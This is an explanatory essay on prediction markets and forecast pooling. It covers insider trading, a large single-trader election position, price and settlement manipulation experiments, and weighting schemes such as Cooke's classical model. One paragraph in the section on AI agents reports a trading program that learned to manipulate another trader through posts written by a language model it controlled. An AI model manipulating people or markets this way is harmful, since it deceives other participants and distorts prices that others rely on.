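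Manifold users often open markets on their own goals, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, examined 6,150 of these markets and found that people succeeded 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with a gap of 0.9 points for outside events. Most of the markets opened at 50%, and the excess optimism appeared within a day as other users traded, even where the person with the goal never placed a bet. It did not appear when the question was about something the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill.

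Redistributing money among the traders would not have solved this problem, because the person with the best information was outside the group. The market's creator, whose goal it was about, supplied 38% of the eventual price movement toward the right answer, much of it late. In markets on outside events, the creator supplied only 9%.

### Insiders

An insider, by contrast, improves a price, but for reasons that make other people uneasy. On April 23, 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information to bet on the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. They allege that he made about $410,000 from thirteen Polymarket trades.

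Gómez-Cram's skill test can't detect someone like this, because one bet is not enough to rule out luck. It classed three suspicious accounts in the Maduro markets as lucky winners. The researchers therefore used a second screen for accounts that opened within a week before an event, bet only on that event, made at least $1,000 and never traded again. It found 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758. Their bets predicted outcomes well, but this is partly circular, since an account had to make a profit to be flagged. Nechepurenko notes that curious newcomers and single-use trading bots fit the same description.

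Other evidence suggests insider trading but doesn't measure it precisely. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective reported that 52% of long-shot bets on military and defence markets paid off, far more than their odds implied. But bets on the same raid all win together, so a few surprising events could account for much of that figure. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the profits of Polymarket's largest winners.

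For someone who only wants an accurate number, weighting by stake has a clear advantage when some traders are insiders. An insider has no track record and can't explain their reasoning without exposing themselves, so money may be the only way for their information to count. This harms the people who trade against them, and everyone else if officials start leaking secrets or changing decisions to win bets. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, would let people trade on information they hold lawfully but stop exchanges from listing contracts that invite corruption. Szakonyi and Hornsby, in *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, also want to ban the most exposed markets, arguing that prosecutions take months while other users can spot and copy a suspicious account at once.

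### The $30 million position

In the best-known case of concentrated money, from the same 2024 election, a single trader using several Polymarket accounts reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Trump. Over the last month of the campaign, Polymarket's average probability of a Trump win was 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's and one to two points above those of the Betfair exchange and British bookmakers.

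Crane and Strumpf don't try to estimate the trader's effect on the price, and the 2.4-point gap could overstate or understate it. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the exchanges had different customers and prices on similar contracts can diverge for no obvious reason. The political scientist Joshua Clinton told DL News that daily price changes in similar 2024 markets were "largely unrelated". The gap could also miss part of the effect, because traders on other sites could see Polymarket's price, and a large purchase there may have raised prices everywhere.

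Trump's victory doesn't show that the trader was well informed, either. Given that Trump won, a constant forecast of 59.5% scores better than Kalshi's average of 57.1% (about 0.164 against 0.184). If Harris had won, it would have scored worse (0.354 against 0.326), and the same position would have looked like an expensive distortion. A large bet also doesn't show intent to mislead. The economist Rajiv Sethi at first suggested that the Trump-leaning prices were likely the result of manipulation, but he withdrew this two weeks later, when the trader's identity and motive were known. The episode does show that one person was able to commit that much money, and that counting accounts would have hidden that it was one person.

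### Limiting the weight of large stakes

The most direct remedy is to limit how much anyone can bet. If each trader in the bridge market may stake at most 50 units, the limit restricts only Carla, and the price rises from 0.53 to about 0.64. That helps if she is wrong, but if she has read the inspection report, the limit keeps most of her information out of the price.

There is little evidence from markets that actually limit stakes. PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219 on the 2024 national race, worse than the markets without such limits but better than the models. In two battleground states it scored 0.193, while Kalshi scored 0.182 on the same days, and in two Senate races their scores were almost equal. Crane and Strumpf think limits stop profit-seeking traders from outweighing partisan ones. On PredictIt in 2016, registered Republicans put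 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%. But PredictIt was also smaller and charged high fees, so the limit may not fully explain its worse scores.

Another remedy is to give everyone the same amount of play money, as the Good Judgment Project did. Outside wealth then has no influence, and any later concentration comes from skill or luck in the market. The bridge price would start at 0.66. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which play money forecast sports about as well as real money, and another in which real money did better on other events. The weakness of play money is that nobody loses anything they could have spent elsewhere. If Siemroth is right, equal budgets also remove the rich trader's reason to buy the engineering report.

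A compromise is to let weight grow with stake, but more slowly. An ordinary market can't do this by itself, because its price responds to every unit of money equally, but someone who has each trader's forecast and stake can calculate the result. With square-root weights, a person with 100 units gets a weight of 10 before scaling, and Carla, with 600, gets about 24.5. Her share falls from 60% to 38%, and the pooled probability is

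(10 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.70 + 24.5 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.80) / 64.5 ≈ 0.60.

Carla can undo this by opening more accounts. If she divides her 600 units equally among six, each has 100 units and a weight of 10. Her total weight is then 60 out of 100, and the result returns to 0.53. Splitting a sum W equally among k accounts gives a total weight of √(kW), which grows with k. With 24 accounts of 25 units, she brings the result down to 0.48 and has more influence than she had when money counted in full.

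Any rule that gives small stakes extra weight per unit, not just the square root, rewards fake identities unless someone checks who is behind each account. Limits per account and equal starting budgets have the same weakness. A rule that gives large stakes extra weight per unit rewards people for combining their money under one name. For splitting and merging to make no difference, the weight of two stakes together must equal the sum of their separate weights. If weight also never falls as the stake rises, it must be proportional to the stake.

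Identity checks make these remedies more practical but work less well for AI systems than for people, because two accounts with different owners may still run on the same model. If the bridge question's two AI systems are copies, treating them as one trader with 200 units cuts their combined weight from 20 to about 14 and lowers the square-root result from 0.60 to 0.58.

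## Can a trader buy a false price?

So far Carla has bet on what she believes. Suppose instead that she owns the ferry the bridge will replace, and wants her bank to think the bridge will be late. She knows the true chance that it will open on time is 0.66, but she bets as if it were 0.40. Under the Kelly rule the price is still 0.53, which is 13 points too low.

She has sold about 313 contracts at 0.53 that are worth 0.66 each on average, so she can expect to lose about 41 units to the other four traders. Her trade is price manipulation, an attempt to move a price without information that justifies the move. Whether it works depends on how other people respond to the chance to take her money.

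### Why a manipulator might help

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that people like Carla can make prices more accurate. Their model follows the economist Albert Kyle's work on markets where nobody can tell an informed order from an uninformed one. They add a manipulator who is willing to lose money to move the price close to a target that the other traders don't know.

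Those traders allow for the push they expect. If they think ferry owners usually push the price down by ten points, they treat a low price as ten points too low and buy until it recovers. Carla can still succeed by pushing harder than they expect. But another manipulator will push less hard than expected, and the price will end up too high. In the model, the manipulator's average target therefore has no effect on prices.

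The remaining error is random, and informed traders can profit from it. The 41 units Carla is giving away might pay for someone to inspect the bridge. When traders are less sure what a manipulator wants, being well informed is more profitable, so people collect more information and the average price can become more accurate.

Hanson defended this view in *Rah Price Manipulators*, an Overcoming Bias post answering the writer Matthew Yglesias. Yglesias feared that coal and oil interests would gladly lose money in a market on climate change if doing so weakened support for clean energy laws. Hanson agreed that a single trade can move the price if others suspect that the trader knows something, but his claim was about the average over all the manipulators and informed traders who might turn up. He added that the theory makes assumptions and is no guarantee.

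One assumption is that informed traders have enough money. Suppose an outsider learns that the true chance of the bridge opening is 0.66 and bets by the Kelly rule, while everyone else keeps betting as before. To raise the price from 0.53 to 0.60, the outsider needs a bankroll of about 1,170 units, more than all the money already in the market. Raising it to 0.65 takes a bankroll of 12,000. A trader who staked a larger share of their bankroll could move the price as far with less money, but would risk ruin if the bridge stayed shut.

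Informed traders must also tell a manipulator from someone who knows more than they do. If the outsider suspects that Carla has read the inspection report, and so moves their estimate halfway from 0.66 to the market price before betting, getting the price to 0.60 takes twice as much money. One reader of Hanson's post asked how an insider could ever move a price if a manipulator couldn't. The market may be unable to tell the two apart in a single case, so traders who correct for manipulation will sometimes ignore real news.

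### Laboratory markets

The first experiments supported Hanson. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 test by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which an asset would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders learned one of the two wrong amounts and half learned the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. Some traders also earned a bonus for a higher median price. The others knew that these traders would try to raise the price, and allowed for it well enough to make the manipulation ineffective.

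In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues tested whether manipulators could fool people who only watched the price. The manipulators shared a target value, set without regard to the asset's true value, and earned a larger bonus when more observers guessed it. They tried to distort prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. In both experiments, though, each manipulator bore their own trading losses but shared the benefits of a false price with the others, so each had a reason to let the others pay for it.

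Deck and colleagues removed that restraint. Eight traders started each round with 300 units of experimental money and a private clue, correct two times in three, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. One manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of the money in the market, and knew the true value. The manipulator's pay depended only on how badly observers were misled, so trading losses didn't matter.

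The benchmark was the price that someone who saw all eight clues would set. If six clues point to 100 and two to 0, the odds favor 100 by 2⁶ to 2², or 16 to 1, and the price should be about 94. Without manipulators, the correlation between average prices and this benchmark was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had more money. With manipulators it was 0.02, so prices carried essentially no information. Offers that nobody had yet accepted remained informative because the manipulators worked mainly through completed trades.

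The researchers deliberately favoured the manipulator, and they ran only one session of each kind. But the conditions are plausible in the bridge market, where Carla has 60% of the money and may care far more about her ferry than about her bets.

A manipulator can also do damage without moving the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers in an experiment relied too little on market prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone had a similar effect and led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market.

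### Attacks on election markets

Real election markets have attracted manipulators for more than a century. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied the election betting that flourished in New York between 1880 and 1944. In 1916 people bet about $158 million there (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, reputedly kept a special fund for betting.

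Rhode and Strumpf found 46 accusations of foul play in the newspapers, 19 of them about outright manipulation. The rest concerned sham bets between friends, or offers that the bettor withdrew as soon as someone accepted. In presidential races, the price moved by nearly 3.5 points on the day of an alleged manipulation and returned to its earlier range within two days. In state and city races, some of the changes seemed to last longer. But the accusations don't prove manipulation, and the researchers couldn't rule out that real news had moved the odds.

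A clearer case occurred on TradeSports, an online exchange, on October 15, 2004. One investor's sales drove the price of a contract on President Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within a few more minutes, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. Rhode and Strumpf calculate that the seller would have lost more than a tenth of the investment by buying the contracts back at once.

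The attack may still have been good value as publicity, because a false price only has to last long enough for a journalist to notice it. The attack used about $20,000, and the *Wall Street Journal* and *Time* covered it. A full-page advertisement in the *Journal* would have cost $200,000.

One of the two researchers also tried moving prices himself, on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange, during the 2000 presidential race. He made eleven planned sets of trades, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to decide which candidate to back. He spent $3,116 in all, about 2% of the market's total volume, and traded late in the evening when few people were watching. On average, the price moved about 4% in the chosen direction within half an hour. Half of the change was gone within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

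The market ran two contracts on the race, one on who would get the most votes and one on vote shares. When the manipulator traded in both at once, the price change lasted about a day, perhaps because a trader with real news would also trade in both. He did this in only four of the eleven trials, so the evidence is thin, but it fits the idea that manipulators do better when they look like insiders.

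### Moving 817 markets at random

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi report a much larger experiment with less reassuring results. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they placed bets on Manifold, a play-money site where users could turn winnings into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in the first group until each market's price rose 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in the second until it fell 5 points, and left the third alone.

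The main weakness of the historical cases is that nobody knows what the price would have been without the attack. Random assignment addresses this because real news should affect all three groups alike on average, so a lasting difference between the "yes" and "no" groups must come from the bets.

| Time after the bets | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups (points) |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 |
| 7 days | 7.5 |
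| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Other traders undid a quarter of the change in the first week, then slowed down. After two months, more than half of it remained. The two-month figure includes 46 markets that had already closed, and without them the gap was 5.9 points.

The researchers' model helps explain why prices recover only partly. Its traders dislike risk, so each buys only a limited number of contracts even when the price looks wrong. In a simulation with eleven traders who learned nothing from the false price, prices recovered only about 40% of the way. If traders treat the price as information, they adopt part of the error as their own belief. When the simulated traders believed the price completely, it did not recover at all.

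Markets with more people and more recent trading resisted better:

- Where at least a typical (median) number of people had traded, 33% of the change disappeared within a week, against 17% elsewhere. In the busiest quarter of markets by number of traders, the figure was 37%.
- Where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, 47% disappeared, against 23% where it did not. An outside forecast gives traders something to check the price against.
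- Where trading in the previous 24 hours was heavier, the gap after a week was 4.9 points, against 8.1 in quieter markets.

Only the last of these differences was significant at the 5% level, and the researchers couldn't assign popularity at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Even in the busiest groups, though, the false bets still had a visible effect on prices after a week.

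Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. Starting in December 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets whose currency could be redeemed for dollars, moving each price by 4 points. The initial gap of 8 points shrank substantially, but some of it remained six days later. In markets with trading in the previous day, 43% of the change disappeared, compared with 51% in similar play-money markets. The sample was too small to show whether that difference was real.

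These findings suggest that the traders Hanson and Oprea's theory relies on to correct manipulated prices often lack the money, confidence or interest to correct them fully. The findings don't directly contradict the theory, because it compares average accuracy in markets with and without manipulators, while the experiment measured how long the effects of particular manipulations lasted.

The size of the push may partly explain the contrast with 2004. A price off by 5 points still looks plausible, whereas a sudden fall from 54 to 10 prompts people to investigate. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest this explanation but didn't test it, because all the pushes in their main experiment were the same size.

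On a market that uses Hanson's scoring rule with b set to 250, a trader who moves a price from 0.55 to its true value of 0.50 can expect to earn about 1.3 units. Moving a price from 0.10 to its true value of 0.54 earns about 150. The second error is nearly nine times as large, but correcting it pays about 120 times as much. A patient manipulator might therefore make several small price moves instead of one large one. Rasooly and Rozzi think that repeated bets of varying size could work better than theirs did.

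### The cost of moving a thin market

Moving a price slightly is also cheap. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any play-money market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, which then sold for $2. In the real-money experiment they spent an average of $15.72 per market, and never more than $175. These markets were quiet, often with a few dozen traders or fewer, so the figures are weak evidence of what it would cost to move a presidential contract for two months.

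But many political markets are small. Kalshi's markets on 24 House districts in 2024 attracted less than $10,000 each on average. The 2004 TradeSports attack used twice that sum to move, for a few minutes, a market with more than $15 million in trading. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied every trade in Intrade's 2012 presidential market and warned in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* that such markets are potentially vulnerable to wealthy partisans, and manipulating a market on a small local race takes less money.

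More money in the market may not fully solve this. The model in the Manifold study predicts that a push of a given size would last longer in a high-value market, because undoing it costs more. A very expensive trade may also look better informed. Nobody has tested either prediction.

### Changing what the contract pays

A trader can also manipulate the result instead of the price. If Carla holds "no" contracts and pays a builder to delay the bridge, she has manipulated the outcome. If the contract depends on what the city's website shows at midnight on June 30, and she gets someone to alter the page, she has manipulated the settlement, the process that decides who gets paid. Betting against her doesn't help in either case, because her contracts really do pay.

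*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports strong signs of such manipulation on Polymarket. In February 2026 the exchange launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader who held the contract could change the result by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the window ended. In a typical window, around 105,000 contracts traded on Polymarket, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin traded on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

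After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The increase was largest when the contract was close to even and a small push could decide the result. In those close cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that real news hadn't caused it.

The researchers then selected the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, without looking at which side had won. In ordinary windows, a side that the market put at 90% or more just before the end lost 1% of the time. In the selected windows where the late trading went against that side, it lost 34% of the time. Polymarket's forecast a few seconds earlier could be very accurate about Bitcoin and still be badly wrong about the contract.

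Of roughly 243,000 accounts, 821 made $8.2 million in these suspicious windows over two months and broke even the rest of the time. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers identified the 821 accounts by their profits, so some may have been lucky rather than manipulative. The pattern of late trading doesn't depend on that list, and hedging explains it poorly because a nearly decided contract leaves little risk to hedge. In a market that weights people by money, the manipulators' winnings would also give them more influence over the next price.

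Better contract design seems to have removed most of the manipulation. In August, after press coverage of the study, Polymarket began to settle the contract on Bitcoin's average price over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. Using the same method, the researchers identified 921 manipulating accounts in the 79 days before the change, with profits of $7.4 million in suspicious windows. Over the next 79 days, those accounts made $8,000. Accounts chosen for high past profits would probably have done worse anyway, but the unusual trading on Binance largely disappeared too. A fifteen-minute contract had shown little sign of manipulation even under the old rule, with a late jump of about 7%.

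### AI agents as correctors and manipulators

Automated traders can monitor markets continuously, so they could in principle correct false prices quickly. In the 2023–24 Manifold experiment, the false prices lasted for weeks even though bots looking for mispriced contracts did a large part of the trading. The study didn't compare markets with and without bots, so prices might have recovered even more slowly without them. Those bots also predated the current generation of AI agents.

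AI correctors would help less if they all misjudged the same questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which ten language-model agents traded on 50 questions. Each started with $100, saw the current price before trading, and kept its winnings for later questions. The agents were all correct or all wrong far more often than they would have been if their errors had been independent. When all ten are wrong, none has a reason to buy the contracts that would correct the price, however much money it has.

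*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, reports that AI agents in Federal Reserve experiments copied others less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. That would make them harder to fool with a false price. But agents can act alike without copying, and another study in the survey found that similar prompts led to correlated trading. No study has established which tendency is stronger in live markets.

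The survey reports one case of manipulation by an AI system. Researchers trained a trading program in a simulation by rewarding it for profit, and let it control a language model that posted on a social media feed. Another trader based its decisions on the mood of the feed. The program learned to manipulate that trader through the posts, and its own profit rose by about 50%.

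## How should past accuracy set the weights?

Carla can distort a market price because money sets the weights. A prediction poll removes that power. Forecasters state probabilities instead of trading and earn scores for accuracy, and a formula combines their forecasts. The formula can give more weight to people with better track records, but someone has to decide how much more.

### The best weights when errors are independent

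For yes/no votes there is an exact answer, provided that voters make their mistakes independently and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that a group is most likely to be right if each voter's weight is

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the voter's chance of being right. The group adds up the weights on each side and picks the heavier side.

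The weights follow from Bayes' rule. A "yes" from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of "yes" by 9, while a "yes" from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. The logarithms of these numbers, 2.20 and 0.41, are the weights, so it takes six 60% voters to outvote one 90% voter. A voter who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

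*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes a committee of two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three other voters who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either expert alone. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the voter's accuracy raises this to 92.7%, because the two experts decide the outcome when they agree and the other three decide it when they don't. With only two voters, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out, log-odds weighting always follows the more accurate one.

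For numerical estimates, the best weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the person's errors. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan derive this in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* for estimates that are independent and unbiased. The variance of a weighted average is the sum of each squared weight times that person's error variance, and these weights minimize this sum.

Suppose two engineers estimate how many days remain until a bridge opens, with typical errors of 10 and 20 days. Their error variances are 100 and 400, so the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate has a typical error of 8.9 days. Equal weights would give a typical error of 11.2 days, which is worse than using the first engineer's estimate alone.

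Steinhardt and Jagadeesan think these weights are too aggressive in practice, because most errors aren't independent. They lean toward dividing by the typical error instead of its square, which gives weights of two thirds and one third. If the engineers' errors are independent, this raises the typical error only slightly, to 9.4 days. They aren't confident in the adjustment, because with some kinds of shared error, the better estimate should get even more weight.

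For probability forecasts, a simple rule is to weight each forecaster by 1 divided by their Brier score. On the bridge question, Ana and the two AI systems get 23% each, Ben gets 17% and Carla 14%. The pooled probability is 0.68, compared with 0.66 under equal weights and 0.53 under weights based on money.

The change from equal weights is small partly because every Brier score includes some unavoidable error. Suppose a forecaster with all the available evidence would still have scored 0.13 on the past questions. Ana's avoidable error is then 0.02, Ben's 0.07 and Carla's 0.12, and weighting by the inverse of those figures gives 0.71. In practice, nobody knows how much of the error was unavoidable.

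### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for weighting professional experts is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis. It deals with uncertain quantities, so it would ask how many days remain until the bridge opens, not whether it will open by June. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the procedure:

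1. Experts answer "seed" questions from their field as well as the questions of interest. The organisers know the seed answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.
2. The calibration score compares these percentiles with the true values. In the long run, 5% of true values should fall below an expert's lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from that pattern by chance.
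3. The information score measures how far the expert's distribution departs from a flat one. For a percentage, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.
4. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.
5. The analyst usually picks the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

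Calibration dominates the product because it varies far more than information does. With ten seed questions, the best possible calibration score is 0.83. An expert gets that score when one true value falls below their range, four fall in each middle part and one falls above. An overconfident expert with three below, two in each middle part and three above would score about 0.002.

Such low scores are common, with 73% of 322 experts in older studies scoring below 0.05. The model can therefore give most of a panel no weight. In a study of ice sheets, two of the ten experts received all the weight. Hanea and Nane reply that experts with zero weight still help set the range of possible values. In the ice-sheet study, removing one zero-weight expert entirely would have cut the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

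The calibration score is also crude when there are few seed questions. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give the same ranges on ten questions, except that one expert's medians exactly match the true value on four of them. That expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the score counts an exact match as falling in the lower half. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into such differences, but if the two experts were equally informative, this difference would more than halve the weight of the one with the exact matches. They recommend at least 15 seed questions for most studies, up from the original eight to ten. A version for yes/no events exists, but it needs many more seed questions and has rarely been used.

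### Does Cooke's model beat equal weights?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. The classical model beat equal weights in all but one study when scored on the same seed questions used to set its weights. Its combined score, calibration times information, was typically 3.36 times that of equal weights.

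That comparison overstates the model's advantage, because it tests the model on the same questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The model still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand, but its typical advantage fell to 1.44.

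On questions not used to set the weights, the model was less well calibrated than equal weights, but it scored higher overall because its distributions were about twice as informative. Whether that gain justifies the poorer calibration depends on accepting Cooke's method of multiplying the two scores, and Cooke co-wrote the study. The model has some support on a different measure, as Eggstaff and colleagues found that its median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of their tests on older studies.

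Robert Clemen was the first to question how the model would do on new questions. He left out one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others. The model won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the sample to 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question is unfair to any method that learns from results. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and it lands each way equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, so their pool gives heads 50%. If an analyst leaves out one toss that landed tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight on the remaining tosses. The pool then gives heads 68%, so it predicts the omitted toss badly. Leaving out a toss that landed heads causes the opposite error. The example shows that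 the test is biased, but not how large the bias was in real studies.

The average also hides some failures. In a study labelled San Diego, the model looked better than equal weights on its own seed questions but did worse at every training-set size. Finding good experts seems crucial. The typical advantage was 1.54 in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 in the others.

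### Credit for improving the crowd

A forecaster can build a good record by agreeing with everyone else on easy questions. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead reward people for making the crowd more accurate. Their contribution-weighted model works as follows:

1. Score the crowd's average forecast on each resolved question, on a scale where 100 is perfect.
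2. Remove one person's forecast, score the new average, and subtract this from the original score.
3. Average these differences over all the questions the person answered. This is their contribution.
4. Drop everyone whose contribution is negative, and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

If the bridge opens, the crowd's forecast of 0.66 scores 88.4. Without Carla the average would have been 0.725, which scores 92.4, so her contribution on this question is −4.0. Ana's is −1.0, Ben's is +0.7, and each AI system's is +2.5. Ana's contribution is negative because her forecast, though above 0.50, pulled the average down. A real application would average each forecaster's contributions over many questions.

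The method also partly corrects for duplicate forecasts. If only one AI system had taken part, its contribution would have been 4.7. Adding a second with the same forecast cuts each system's contribution to 2.5, because removing either one still leaves that forecast in the crowd.

Budescu and Chen tested the model on current-events forecasts from 1,233 volunteers on a website, then on economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. It beat both the simple average and weights based on people's own past scores. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later supported it with data from a multi-year geopolitical tournament. Chen adds that it works best when the crowd includes trained forecasters or teams. The method's developers ran all of these tests.

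### Multiplicative weights

Another approach starts everyone with the same weight and updates the weights as each question resolves. It multiplies each person's weight by e^(−B/2), where B is their Brier score on that question, then rescales the weights to add to 1. The computer scientists Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth pioneered this family of methods in the late 1980s. A market of Kelly bettors updates the bettors' wealth in much the same way, but with log loss and without the division by two.

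The attraction is a guarantee about regret, which is how much worse the pool does than the best contributor. For n contributors and any sequence of outcomes,

pool's total Brier score ≤ best contributor's total + 2 ln n.

The proof follows the average of the n weights before any rescaling, starting from 1:

- The final average is at least the best contributor's weight divided by n, which is e^(−best total/2)/n.
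- Each question multiplies the average by the weighted mean of everyone's e^(−B/2). That quantity is a concave function of the forecast, so its mean can't exceed its value at the pooled forecast. The final average is therefore at most e^(−pool's total/2).
- Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives the bound.

With five contributors, total regret is at most 3.22. Like the limit for a Kelly market, this limit is weak over a short record, since over ten questions it allows an average regret of 0.32 per question. It holds even if the contributors' errors aren't independent.

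Unlike inverse-Brier weights, these weights depend on how long the records are. If the five bridge forecasters had earned their scores on the same 20 questions, Carla would have 9% of the weight and the pool would be 0.70. After 100 questions she would have 0.2%, and the pool would be 0.73.

### The Good Judgment formula

The Good Judgment Project chose its weights based on what would have worked in previous seasons. Atanasov and colleagues describe a formula that first discards older forecasts, keeping only the most recent 20% on each question for ordinary teams. It then gives more weight to people with better Brier scores relative to other forecasters, and to those who update often. Time spent on the site and scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge count too, but less. Finally, it moves the weighted average away from 0.50.

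The most accurate forecaster received about 16 times the weight of the median forecaster in ordinary teams, and about 13 times in elite teams. The influence this gives one person depends on the size of the group. Someone with 16 times everyone else's weight would have less than 4% of the total among 430 people, but 80% among the five bridge forecasters.

The whole formula improved only slightly on a simple average. Choosing who took part mattered more than how the formula weighted them.

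### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasting researchers have often found that simple averages do at least as well as averages with weights fitted to past data. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. Much of the explanation is that the best weights have to be estimated, and the estimates contain errors.

If the two engineers' typical errors were 10 and 12 days instead of 10 and 20, the best weight for the first would be 0.59, and equal weights would be off by 0.09. Weights estimated from ten past errors for each engineer would typically be off by about 0.15. Assuming independent errors that follow a bell curve, equal weights are the better choice until each engineer has a record of about 29 estimates. Even perfect weights would only reduce the combined estimate's typical error from 7.8 days to 7.7. With the original errors of 10 and 20 days, equal weights are off by 0.30,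 and a few past estimates are enough to do better.

Track records are often short. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that 516 experts in 49 classical-model studies gave 6,508 answers to seed questions, or about 13 each. Colson and Cooke found that experts' weights changed sharply with the choice of seed questions until each set included about 70% of the questions.

The log-odds rule is especially unreliable for short records, because a voter who has been right three times out of three has an estimated p of 1 and so gets infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that no rule is best for every possible set of true abilities once people have to estimate them. For short records they analyse a safer weight, the share of correct answers minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it can't take full advantage of one outstanding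 expert.

### How many questions does it take to measure skill?

Ana's past Brier score is 0.15 and Ben's is 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, using the usual 5% significance threshold, each of them needs about

2 × (2.8 × SD / 0.05)²

resolved questions. SD is the standard deviation of a person's scores from one question to the next, and the formula assumes that the two people's scores are independent. In the Good Judgment data, the SD for combined forecasts was between about 0.12 and 0.17 on the single-outcome scale. Individuals' scores probably vary more. A well-calibrated person who always answers 0.20 or 0.80, and never updates, has an SD of 0.24.

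| Assumption | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| SD of 0.15, independent scores | About 140 each |
| SD of 0.15, same questions, scores correlated at 0.5 | About 70 |
| SD of 0.24, independent scores | About 360 each |

Asking both people the same questions helps because hard questions worsen both their scores, so comparing the scores cancels out some of the effect of difficulty. But even 70 questions can take a long time to resolve. Good Judgment's seasons lasted about nine months and had between 85 and 147 resolved questions.

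One season's record contains some information about accuracy in the next. Among ordinary forecasters in Good Judgment's polls, the correlation between people's accuracy rankings in consecutive seasons was 0.37 to 0.44. In its prediction markets, where the rankings used earnings, it was only 0.18 to 0.25. Atanasov and colleagues had expected a lower correlation in the markets because a single large bet can determine a trader's results. These figures exclude the top 2%, who moved to elite groups, so they may understate how much skill persists.

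A correlation of about 0.4 suggests keeping roughly 40% of each person's distance from the average and treating the rest as luck. The five bridge forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.18, so Ana's 0.15 becomes 0.168 and Carla's 0.25 becomes 0.208. Weighting by inverse Brier score then gives 0.67, between the equal-weight result and the original 0.68.

### AI systems and missing records

A new version of an AI model has no record. One option is to use its predecessor's record, but that can be badly out of date, given how quickly Metaculus's best bots caught up with professionals. Another is to treat the new version as average until it has a score. If both AI systems in the bridge example start at 0.18, the pool is again 0.67.

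An AI system can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, which should make its skill easier to measure. But no one can score its answers to open questions until the outcomes are known, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

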